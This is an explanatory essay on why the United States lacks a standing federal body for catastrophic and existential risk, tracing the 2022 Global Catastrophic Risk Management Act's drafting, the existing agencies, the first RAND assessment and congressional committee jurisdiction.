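# Why the United States has no standing federal body for catastrophic and existential risk

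## What a standing body would be and what exists instead

The United States has no permanent federal office responsible for the full range of events that could cripple civilisation or end the human species. Separate agencies handle particular dangers. NASA looks for asteroids, the Department of Energy maintains nuclear warheads, and the Department of Health and Human Services pays for vaccines against possible outbreaks. Presidents also set up temporary task forces when a new danger draws attention. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (the 2022 Act), which treats these dangers as one subject. The bill began as a plan for an interagency task force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. As passed, it requires an assessment and a report every ten years but creates no office.

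### The legal definitions

The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of any event "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ...". Philosophers often also use the term for a collapse from which the survivors never recover. Under the statutory definitions, a war whose few million survivors never recovered would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

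Neither definition sets a numerical threshold for deaths or damage, so officials have to judge what is large enough to count. The first assessment under the Act, written at the research organisation RAND (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), opens with the same wording.

The Act gives six examples of the threats it covers: severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt and severe changes in the climate, and accidents or deliberate harm involving emerging technologies. The list is open-ended. Artificial intelligence falls under emerging technologies, though the list does not name it, and an engineered virus would fit under both emerging technologies and pandemics.

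The same section also defines "catastrophic incident", which has a much lower threshold: a natural or man-made disaster that brings extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption to "an area". Hurricane Katrina would qualify. The distinction matters in practice because American disaster relief mostly works by moving people and supplies from intact places to the damaged one, and a nuclear war or supervolcanic eruption might leave few intact places to draw on.

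### Five requirements

Plenty of federal offices do something about at least one of the six threats, so whether a standing all-hazards body exists depends on what would count as one. A reasonable test has five parts:

- The body is permanent. It has no end date, and a new president does not have to create it again.
- It covers every kind of catastrophe, including kinds that nobody has yet put on a list.
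- It has a mandate in law, so that an official who neglects the work is neglecting a legal duty.
- It has its own staff and money. People on loan from other agencies do not suffice, since their home agencies can call them back.
- It has some authority over other agencies, such as a right to obtain information from them, to review their budgets or to assign them tasks.

The last requirement, some authority over other agencies, is the most open to dispute. An office that only studied catastrophic risk and published its findings could still be useful. But other agencies control the satellites, laboratories, stockpiles and weapons, so an office with no authority over them could identify a gap but not fix it. The test requires only "some" authority because the office would not need to command the Pentagon. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the spending plans of the whole executive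 branch, already combines these features. It is permanent, rests on statute, has its own staff and can make other agencies change their plans.

Two recent measures do part of what a standing body would do. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on artificial intelligence with 120 days to report, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The task force is not permanent and deals with a single hazard. The 2022 Act's duties recur indefinitely and cover all hazards, but they fall on two officials with other jobs, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must coordinate with senior designees from a list of seventeen entries in the U.S. Code, which includes the national security adviser, the Treasury Secretary, the heads of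 NASA and the National Science Foundation, and any other stakeholders the two officials think appropriate.

### The existing bodies in late 2026

Seven bodies come closest to meeting the test or handle one of the six threats directly.

| Body | Location and current leadership | Permanent? | Hazards | Legal mandate | Own staff and money | Authority over other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
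| FEMA | Department of Homeland Security; Senate-confirmed administrator since August 2026 | Yes | Domestic disasters of all kinds | Yes | Yes; more than 20,000 employees | Can assign tasks once the president declares a disaster or emergency |
| National Security Council staff | Executive Office of the President; Marco Rubio is national security adviser | The council is; the staff's shape changes with each president | Whatever the president chooses | Yes, to advise and coordinate | Small staff, many on loan | Convenes agencies; binding orders come from the president |
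| Planetary Defense Coordination Office | NASA | Yes | Asteroids and comets | Yes | A share of NASA's science budget | Coordination only |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) | Executive Office of the President; one official on loan from July 2026 | Yes, in law | Biological threats | Yes | Up to 25 employees in law; almost none in practice | "Strategic direction", with little power to compel |
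| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) | Department of Health and Human Services; a principal deputy is in charge | Yes | Public health emergencies | Yes | Yes | Runs several health programmes; coordinates elsewhere |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Department of Energy | Yes | Nuclear weapons and materials | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce; acting director | Depends on the department's leadership | Artificial intelligence | Directives from the Commerce Secretary | $10 million a year | None |

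No row meets all five requirements. FEMA comes closest on paper. Its governing law covers natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters, and its workforce is far larger than that of any White House office. After a presidential declaration, it can also assign other agencies specific tasks and reimburse them. But it lacks a role in preventing catastrophes. FEMA can plan to feed people after a nuclear exchange, but it has no part in making the exchange less likely, and no authority over a laboratory that is altering a dangerous virus.

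FEMA's own position is also unsettled. Within days of returning to office, Trump threatened to abolish the agency. Cameron Hamilton, its temporary head in 2025, lost the job after publicly opposing abolition, then returned as its Senate-confirmed head in August 2026 (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*). He is the first permanent administrator of Trump's second term and takes over after large staff losses, with a further overhaul still promised (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

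The National Security Council staff has strengths that FEMA lacks. A 1947 statute created the council, and its staff works close enough to the president to bring quarrelling departments together. A president could assign it supervolcanoes as well as missiles but doesn't have to, and a staff that handles wars and hostage crises has reason to put off a danger that may not arrive this century. Other duties also compete for its leader's attention. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from the health policy organisation KFF, listed Rubio in November 2026 as both national security adviser and Secretary of State.

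The pandemic office (OPPR) is the closest thing to a small-scale model of a standing body. Its founding statute, the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, makes the director the president's principal adviser on pandemics and a member of the National Security Council. The director is to provide "strategic direction" to the heads of other agencies, but the details give the position less authority than that phrase suggests. Other agencies are "authorized" but not required to give the director information, and the director can borrow an agency's staff only if its head agrees. The office covers only biological threats, and the White House divided even that work. In a story carried by the Texas television station KVIA, Raj Panjabi, a former National Security Council official, told reporters that the council's staff took global biosecurity while OPPR took domestic threats.

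In practice the office has barely functioned since mid-2025, when it was left with no staff. The administration brought in one health official, Sara Brenner, in July 2026, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Around the start of December, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*.

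News stories sometimes also call ASPR the "pandemic preparedness office", but it is a separate and much more substantial body in the health department. The U.S. Code puts its head, an assistant secretary, in charge of the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, and of the authority that funds advanced work on vaccines and drugs. The assistant secretary also coordinates the national stockpile of medical supplies. The president's choice for the post needs Senate approval. CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward* reports that a Senate committee backed Sean Kaufman in July 2026. ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) shows that Kaufman's title was still principal deputy in late October.

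The phrase "all-hazards" in ASPR's statute applies to public health emergencies rather than catastrophes in general. It means that ASPR should be ready for mass illness or injury from any cause, whether a virus, a chemical release or a radiological attack. That is broader than OPPR's remit, but it covers the medical consequences of a catastrophe and leaves out the food supply, the power grid and most of what might prevent the event.

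The two remaining bodies with a secure legal basis have even narrower roles. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The office finds and tracks objects that could strike the Earth and coordinates plans for deflecting one. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which Congress created in a 1999 defence law, maintains the nuclear arsenal and works to keep weapons material out of the wrong hands. The president and the military, not the agency, decide when to use the weapons, and the risk of nuclear war depends largely on those decisions.

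CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has the least secure position of the seven. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a new emphasis on the commercial potential of AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). By October 2026 it had its present name. Its access to unreleased models comes through agreements with developers such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which the centre renegotiated to fit the secretary's directives, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explained. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent body.)

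The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British equivalent gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The same story reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Such a move might give the centre more influence, but it would also tie the work more closely to whoever is president.

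### How a federal office begins and ends

The bodies in the table differ largely because of how they were created. The most durable way to create one is by statute. Both chambers of Congress pass a bill, the president signs it, and the office then exists in law until Congress changes that law. Few such bills pass on their own. Congress passed the 2022 Act as part of that year's defence authorisation law, and created the pandemic office in a much larger public health and spending package.

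A president can also create an office by executive order, an instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress but must stay within the president's existing powers. Jimmy Carter created FEMA this way in 1979, under a reorganisation plan that Congress had allowed to take effect, and Congress later gave the agency a fuller basis in statute. A department secretary can set up a smaller office using the department's existing powers and budget.

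Creating a body by statute or order does not by itself fund it. Federal spending normally takes two decisions. An authorisation is the law that creates an office or programme, and it often states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation is the law that releases the money, usually for one year. The section of the U.S. Code immediately before the 2022 Act is an example of an authorisation. For fiscal year 2008 it authorised 1.1 times FEMA's 2007 funding for administration and operations, and it raised the figure by another tenth in each of the next two years, to about 1.33 times the 2007 level in 2010. FEMA could not spend any of this money until an appropriations law provided it. The section authorises nothing after 2010, but Congress has continued to fund FEMA.

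Supporters of a new all-hazards office would have to win approval to create it and then win funding for it every year. The statute behind the pandemic office, for example, limits its staff but does not specify an amount of funding.

How a federal office can be ended or changed depends on how it was created. An office created by statute lasts until Congress repeals the statute or the statute expires. One created by executive order lasts until a president revokes the order, which takes a signature. If a cabinet secretary created the office, an announcement can change its name and purpose, as happened with the AI Safety Institute.

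An office can also remain in law while doing almost nothing. In the story that KVIA carried, a Georgetown University professor of global health law said that a president cannot dismantle an agency that Congress has set up, but other experts said that a president can greatly weaken one by leaving it without staff or funds. When NOTUS asked about OPPR, the White House said three presidential councils were jointly handling its functions. OPPR's legal mandate was intact, but most of the people meant to carry it out were elsewhere. The test therefore treats permanence and staff as separate requirements.

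### Structural and contingent obstacles

Explanations for the missing body usually point to the way Congress divides its work among committees, the interests of existing agencies, the small political reward for preventing rare disasters, the partisan associations of existential risk, the cuts since 2025, and the president's control over White House staffing. An obstacle is structural if it persists across administrations because it rests on constitutional incentives, the rules of the House or Senate, or the legal division of work among agencies. For example, the House rules that decide which committees receive a bill apply to both parties. An obstacle is contingent if it depends on who holds office, current opinion or recent events, as with a president's dislike of a predecessor's project, which the next president may not share.

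Some obstacles are partly structural and partly contingent. A president's legal freedom to leave a White House post empty is structural, but the decision to use it is contingent. The labels are also a poor guide to an obstacle's strength. A structural obstacle may only cause delay, while a contingent one can be decisive if it is present in the one month when a bill could pass.

Showing that an obstacle explains the absence of a standing body, and didn't just coincide with it, requires answering three questions. The first is how the obstacle works, meaning who does what to stop or weaken a proposal. The second is whether it was present when there was a chance to create a body. The cuts that began in 2025, for example, cannot explain what Congress left out of the 2022 Act, though they may help explain why nobody has restored it. The third is whether the obstacle has ever been overcome. The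 2022 Act, which requires a report every ten years, became law on December 23, 2022, and the statute creating a White House office for pandemics became law on December 29, so whatever blocked an office for all hazards did not stop Congress from creating one for a single hazard at about the same time.

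## How a proposed permanent committee became a report every ten years

The 2022 Act began as a bill "to establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk". Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on June 23, 2022 with Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and Portman was its senior Republican, so the bill had strong backing in the first committee to consider it. Six months later Congress enacted a version that kept the name and many of the duties but dropped the interagency committee.

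### The committee in the original bill

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) gave the president 90 days after enactment to set up the committee. FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience and a senior representative of the president were to co-chair it. The membership list had sixteen entries covering most of the government, from the national security adviser and the Director of National Intelligence to the heads of NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Reserve. The president could add others.

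The president and the committee then had a chain of tasks, nearly all with deadlines:

- Within a year of enactment, they owed Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, including expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years.
- Within 180 days of that assessment, the president owed a second report on continuity plans, which are the arrangements for keeping essential government functions running when normal operations fail.
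- Also within a year of enactment, they owed a strategy for meeting the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophe, with an implementation plan 90 days later.
- Within a year of that plan, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to lead a national exercise to test it.

This committee would have met three of the five requirements for a standing body. The bill set no end date for it, covered every kind of catastrophe and gave it a basis in statute. But the bill provided no staff or money, and it gave the committee no right to demand information from agencies, review their budgets or assign them work. Although the committee would have been permanent, the June text required only one assessment, so after the exercise and the president's report on it, the committee would have had no remaining legal duties.

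Had the bill passed unchanged, it would have created a permanent forum rather than a full office. But unlike the enacted law, it would have provided two named chairs, one of them acting for the president, who could call the agencies together in a year when no report was due.

The sponsors presented the committee as the bill's main instrument. Portman argued in their joint announcement, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs), that COVID-19 had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared". The announcement listed AI systems gone awry, new strains of disease, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares, and proposed the interagency committee as the way to assess them.

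### Four versions of the text

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took up the bill on August 3. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute, which replaced the bill's entire text. According to the committee's account, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the substitute incorporated technical drafting help from agencies, added members to the interagency committee and changed the reporting and exercise requirements. The account lists six Democrats and four Republicans as present. They approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

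The House referred a companion bill to two committees and took no action on it after July 29, according to Congress Docket's bill-tracking page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. The sponsors turned to the annual defence authorisation bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it nearly every year. The Congressional Record (2022) for September 28 shows that Portman filed the text as an amendment to the defence bill, with the interagency committee still in it. The Congressional Record (2022) for October 11 contains a second amendment, filed for Peters and Portman together, without the committee. Negotiations over the final defence law brought further changes.

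| Provision | Introduced, June 23 | Approved in committee, August 3 | Defence bill amendment, October 11 | Enacted, December 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | Yes, within 90 days | Yes, within 90 days | No | No |
| Who must produce the assessment | The president | The president | Secretary of Homeland Security | The secretary, with the FEMA administrator |
| Role of other agencies | Committee members | Committee members | The secretary consults their representatives | The two officials coordinate with their designees |
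| Entries on the list of agencies | 17 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Director of National Intelligence | Listed | Listed | Absent | Absent |
| Chair of the Federal Reserve | Listed | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Secretary of Transportation | Absent | Absent | Listed | Listed |
| Assessment | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Estimate of cumulative risk | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 30 years |
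| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity of government | Yes | Yes, expanded | No | No |
| Plan for civilians' basic needs | Separate strategy, due in a year | Annexes to existing plans, no date | Annexes to existing plans, no date | Annexes to existing plans, no date |

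The ten-year cycle entered the bill in August, in the version that the U.S. Senate (2022) printed under the same title. The committee was still in the bill then and had just gained more members. The August text gave it recurring work, which fixed the main weakness of the June text. In October the drafters removed the committee, which was to help with that work, but kept the ten-year cycle.

The revisions also moved the duty from the president to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The first two versions made the president responsible, who can direct every department. The October text made the secretary responsible, who has no power to direct the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy. The final wording, in the U.S. Code, made the FEMA administrator a partner in coordinating the assessment, rather than someone the secretary consults. It also replaced consultation of "senior representatives"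 with coordination with "senior designees". Neither wording requires these people to meet as a group or to stay in touch after the report is finished.

The list of agencies to consult changed little, but the October text made one important cut by removing the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's long-range forecasts. The Senate committee had cited the council's 2021 forecast, *Global Trends 2040*, in arguing for the bill. The October text still required a review of intelligence collection and early warning systems, but the final text dropped that too. DHS can still consult the intelligence agencies or the Federal Reserve as "other stakeholders", but it is not required to.

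In the law, the estimate of cumulative risk, meaning the total chance of a catastrophe and how bad it would be, still covers 30 years. The forecast of whether the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly, and why, was cut to ten years. The cut may make sense because a ten-year forecast runs until the next report, but it excludes slower changes, such as severe warming late in the 30-year period.

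The report on continuity of government was removed in October and never restored. It would have assessed whether the government's own plans could maintain essential functions after a global catastrophe, and included a budget proposal for making them adequate. In August the senators had added a review of gaps in technology and a plan to involve senior leaders in exercises. The rest of the law deals with assessing risks and caring for civilians, and is largely written on the assumption that a federal government would survive to provide that care.

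The definition of a "global catastrophic and existential threat" also changed. In the three earlier texts, it meant a threat that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation at the global scale, or lead to human extinction. The enacted definition refers to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Extinction remains in the separate definition of existential risk, but a threat can now qualify through its effect on infrastructure alone, as a long failure of the national power grid might. This change brings the subject closer to FEMA's ordinary work.

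### Why the committee disappeared

The change happened between September 28 and October 11, 2022, the dates of the two amendments. Neither amendment identifies who asked for it, and the record does not explain the October one. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, formally submitted the October amendment, but the Congressional Record's *Amendments Submitted and Proposed* (2022) shows him filing amendments for other senators the same day, so his submitting it is weak evidence that he wrote it. The Senate committee's report does not explain the change either. It is dated December 13, ten days before the Act became law, but it describes the August text and still recommends an interagency committee. The original bill reached the Senate calendar the same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*.

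Any account of the motive is therefore an inference, though the dates and texts make some explanations more likely than others.

Cost is an unlikely reason for dropping the committee. Somebody may have worried about it in private, but there was no official figure at the time. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, did not send its estimate until November 9, four weeks after the committee had been removed from the bill. It found no effect on direct spending, which does not need a yearly appropriation, and an effect on revenue of at most $500,000 over ten years. It did not estimate discretionary costs, which depend on yearly appropriations. Staff time, studies and a national exercise would mostly be discretionary, so the estimate covered almost none of what the bill would have cost to carry out.

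Open party conflict is also a poor explanation for the committee's removal. A Republican wrote the bill with a Democrat, one more senator from each party joined them in August, and both original sponsors put their names to the version without the committee. They accepted the change, though they may not have wanted it. They had reason to take a weaker text that could pass, because Portman was about to retire and any bill that had not passed by early January 2023 would lapse with the outgoing Congress.

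The most plausible explanation is that the drafters narrowed the bill to involve only one department. The October amendment combined more than a dozen measures under the heading of homeland security and governmental affairs, and the drafters rewrote the catastrophic risk provisions to give every duty to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Limiting the duties to one department gives other committees and departments less reason to object. The drafters also dropped the intelligence director, whose agencies answer to different committees, which is consistent with this explanation.

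Another part of the same package supports the explanation. It would have required the secretary to set up an Economic Security Council of the heads of DHS's own components, meeting at least quarterly. The drafters were evidently willing to create a new standing council if it stayed within a single department. They removed the council that spanned departments and answered to the president.

The fit is imperfect because the chair of the Federal Reserve, who is well outside the reach of DHS, stayed on the October list and was dropped only in the final law. That suggests more than one round of bargaining, perhaps with different objectors. The White House may also have resisted a law that told the president to create a committee and set its agenda. If so, it probably objected after August, because by then the senators had already incorporated the agencies' technical comments and kept the committee.

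### The first assessment

The law gave the secretary one year to send Congress the first report, so it was due by December 23, 2023. The assessment came out about ten months late. RAND's newsletter issue *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it on October 31, 2024, and Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) says DHS published it within the same two weeks.

DHS had given the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it under contract, where Willis and colleagues carried out the study. The department's science directorate and FEMA requested it, and the directorate sponsored it. The report is the government's assessment in the sense that DHS commissioned it, but it carries the standard notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion. It is unconfirmed whether the secretary also delivered the department's own formal report to the four congressional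 committees named in the law.

The study covers the six threats that the Act gives as examples. The researchers limited one of these, the broad category of "emerging technologies", to AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Solar flares, which the bill's sponsors had named in 2022, appear as a worked example of how to manage a risk rather than getting their own assessment.

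The team reviewed existing research from academic databases and government sources, using only unclassified and non-sensitive material. In one of the larger searches, they found 625 journal articles from 2013 to 2023 that combined risk assessment and global catastrophe with at least one of the six hazards. Climate change accounted for 251 of these and supervolcanoes for 16. For each hazard, the researchers asked what causes the risk, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, whether the risk will change in the next decade and what could reduce it.

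Because the statute has no numerical threshold, the report needed a definition of catastrophe. It uses one from a paper for the United Nations disaster office, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but only alongside other measures. According to the report, that threshold alone ignores harm to governments and ways of life, and cancer already kills about 10 million people a year. The report therefore also covers damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of societies and the loss of what it calls human capability.

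Their main finding was that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. The risks from the two natural hazards, supervolcanoes and impacts from space, were stable or falling. Human activity was increasing the other four risks, although the size of the change for AI was too uncertain to judge with confidence.

The evidence behind these judgements varies enormously:

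- An asteroid about 3,000 metres across, large enough for global devastation, strikes roughly once in 10 million years. That works out at about three chances in a million over 30 years.
- A supervolcano of the largest class erupts about once in 15,000 years, or about one chance in 500 over 30 years.
- Warming of more than 4°C has an estimated probability below 1 per cent. The researchers considered 2°C likely, and catastrophic in some places but not globally.
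- Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent.
- There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence on which to judge a laboratory accident or an engineered germ.
- For AI there is little empirical evidence about either likelihood or consequences.

A spread like this is the best argument for the researchers' decision not to put probabilities at the centre of the report. Their first reason was that the evidence for several hazards is so sparse that they would have little confidence in any number, even one obtained by systematically questioning experts. Their second was that the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. Adding up the probabilities has a similar problem. If the well-measured one in 500 for a supervolcano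 is added to a nuclear estimate that could be almost anything, the total is almost entirely the nuclear guess.

The first item the law requires in each report is a set of expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, covering both likelihood and consequences. The law requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it attaches no such condition to the cumulative estimate. Yet Willis and colleagues left that estimate out of their list of tasks and included only a description of what limits it. Their scientific reasons may be sound, but Congress could have learned at least how wide the disagreement is from an imprecise official range. DHS, not its contractor, was responsible for supplying one.

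The study also gives some idea of how much federal agencies coordinated without a committee. The law lists sixteen sets of officials whose designees should take part. The acknowledgements thank several people at DHS and FEMA and one at the Department of Health and Human Services, but nobody identified as working for the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the State Department or NASA. This is weak evidence of limited coordination, because the acknowledgements also mention many unnamed helpers and DHS may have consulted other departments separately. The study's reliance on unclassified sources is stronger evidence. It made the report easy to publish but left out the government's secret knowledge of foreign arsenals and weapons laboratories, which bears directly on nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

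Willis and colleagues made five recommendations, addressed to "the United States and other countries":

- Build comprehensive risk assessments into the management of these risks.
- Set up a larger and better coordinated programme of federally funded research.
- Write plans and strategies where the evidence is good enough to support them.
- Expand international discussion and cooperation.
- Adapt planning to the uncertainties that research cannot remove.

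None of the five calls for a new office or committee, and none assigns the work to a particular official. Some of the findings could still be used to argue for such a body. The researchers traced changes across the hazards to four common factors: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development, and the way the hazards affect one another. An agency that handles only one hazard is badly placed to track these factors. The researchers also called for continual monitoring of risks, including ones nobody has yet recognised, whereas the law requires a new assessment only once a decade.

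The next report is due in December 2033. The wait matters least for asteroids and most for AI, where the searches for the first assessment included nothing published after 2023. DHS could update the assessment sooner, but the law does not require it to.

### The annexes and the exercise

The Act also requires DHS and FEMA to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, one of the documents that set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for keeping civilians safe and meeting their basic needs after a catastrophic incident. The strategy must cover public warnings in times of heightened threat, supplies of essential goods, help from allied countries, and what to do if several kinds of infrastructure fail for a long time. DHS must then lead an exercise to test the strategy.

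The October text required planners to assume that power, transport, communications, water, health care and finance might all be down, that state and local governments were equally affected or largely unable to function, and that the military was fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. Ordinary disaster relief depends on help from places that are still intact, and these assumptions rule out most of them. A serious plan built on them would be the closest thing in federal planning to preparation for a global catastrophe.

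But the annexes deal only with the aftermath. Willis and colleagues divided risk management into reducing a risk's likelihood, disrupting the mechanism that causes harm, limiting the severity of the effects, and improving response and recovery. The annexes mainly address the last of these. The researchers listed no response or recovery options for AI because it was too uncertain how a catastrophe might unfold. Their suggestions for AI were all about making systems safe beforehand and overseeing them in use, which is outside FEMA's work.

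In August, before the committee was dropped, the senators also removed the deadline for this part of the law. If the June schedule had become law on December 23, 2022, the strategy would have been due a year later and the exercise by about March 2025. The August text turned the strategy into annexes with no due date and required the exercise within a year of the annexes' completion. The October text kept that arrangement, and the enacted section on the annexes also sets no date for them.

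In October 2024 Willis and colleagues still described their assessment as the foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the annexes had not yet been written. Congress set no deadline for the annexes, and whether DHS has since completed them or held the exercise is unconfirmed.

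## How congressional committees divide the subject

Neither chamber of Congress has a permanent committee for catastrophic risk, so a bill covering the whole subject touches the work of many committees, and several of them can slow it down. The House has 20 permanent committees and the Senate has 16. They hold hearings on bills, rewrite them and decide which ones go to the full chamber, and most bills never get that far. Removing the interagency committee from the draft of the 2022 Act and giving the remaining duties to one department probably also left fewer congressional committees with a reason to object.

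### How a bill reaches a committee

Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* lists the subjects in each committee's jurisdiction, meaning the subjects on which bills go to that committee. The Senate has a similar list in its Rule XXV. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* explains that the Senate list covers subjects rather than agencies. A committee's jurisdiction over an agency therefore usually depends on the work the agency does, and an agency that does many kinds of work answers to many committees.

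After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, though in practice the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, chooses them. The Speaker normally names a primary committee and may add others, each to consider the provisions within its own subjects. The additional committees can leave the bill alone until the Speaker sets them a deadline. A chair who doesn't object to the bill often gives up the committee's right to consider it in return for a letter confirming that the committee keeps its claim to the subject.

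The Senate usually sends a bill to a single committee, the one whose subject predominates. The predominant subject can be hard to determine. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of forestry, where Rule XXV assigns forests on the public domain to one committee and other forests to another, so the choice may depend on who owns the land. A chair who loses the referral still has a way to stop the bill, because senators pass most minor bills by unanimous consent and one objection prevents that.

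Once a bill is in committee, the chair largely controls its timing. The House *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) provide for a monthly meeting, which the chair may cancel after consulting the senior member of the minority. Bills normally go to a subcommittee within two weeks. If a bill concerns more than one subcommittee, the chair can send it to several at once or to one after another. A broad bill that has already been referred to several committees can therefore face the same difficulty again within one of them.

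Committee chairs guard their subjects because jurisdiction brings influence. Agencies answer a chair's letters promptly when the chair can rewrite the laws they work under, and industries give money to the members who write their rules. *Turf Wars* (1997), by the political scientist David King, describes how committees also acquire subjects that the written rules don't mention. When a new problem appears, the parliamentarian sends early bills to the committee with the best claim, and later referrals tend to follow that precedent. Chairs therefore have reason to hold hearings on a new subject early and to resist any bill that might set a precedent for another committee.

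In 1974 a House select committee under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, proposed to bring together subjects scattered across committees, such as energy and the environment. Committee chairs who stood to lose subjects fought the plan together with allied interest groups, and the House adopted a much weaker one.

### A bill for an all-hazards office

Suppose a member of Congress introduces a bill to create an Office of Global Catastrophic Risk inside the Executive Office of the President. The director would cover all six threats named in the 2022 Act, lead planning for catastrophe response, obtain information from any agency, and review agencies' budgets. The table shows the committees with the clearest claims to the bill and the subjects they could cite. The Senate subjects come from the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, unless the table notes otherwise.

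| Part of the bill | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Energy and Commerce (public health and quarantine); Agriculture (animal diseases) | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (public health); Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry (animal diseases) |
| Nuclear war | Armed Services (military applications of nuclear energy); Foreign Affairs (relations with other nations) | Armed Services (national security aspects of nuclear energy); Foreign Relations (international aspects of nuclear energy, treaties) |
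| Asteroids | Science, Space, and Technology (outer space, NASA) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (nonmilitary space sciences) |
| Volcanoes | Natural Resources (the Geological Survey) | Energy and Natural Resources (public lands; the Geological Survey by custom) |
| Climate | Energy and Commerce (energy policy); Science, Space, and Technology (environmental research) | Environment and Public Works (air pollution, environmental policy); Energy and Natural Resources (energy policy); Commerce, Science, and Transportation (weather and atmosphere) |
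| Artificial intelligence | Science, Space, and Technology (scientific research, the standards institute); Energy and Commerce (interstate commerce, communications) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (technology policy, standards) |
| Disaster response | Transportation and Infrastructure (federal management of emergencies and natural disasters); Homeland Security (management of DHS, preparedness for terrorism) | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (DHS, under a 2004 resolution) |
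| White House organisation | Oversight and Government Reform (reorganisation of the executive branch) | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (reorganisation of the executive branch) |

That makes nine committees in the House and eight in the Senate. The Senate's lists of committee subjects don't include the words "pandemic", "asteroid", "volcano", "climate" or "artificial intelligence", so committees' claims to these subjects rest on broader headings and past referrals. Jurisdiction over AI is the least settled, and the Senate Judiciary Committee could also claim parts of it through patents and civil liberties.

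Few bills would reach all seventeen. The Speaker sent the House companion of the 2022 Act to only two committees, and the Senate version went to one, although both covered the same threats. Referral depends more on what a bill would change in law than on the dangers it discusses, so sponsors can avoid most of the committees by limiting the powers a bill grants. A two-page bill that created a White House office to study catastrophes and advise the president could plausibly go to Oversight and Government Reform alone in the House, and to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs alone in the Senate. If the bill also let the office demand data from the health department, the health committees would have a reason to ask for it, and a power over nuclear weapons budgets would bring in the Armed Services committees.

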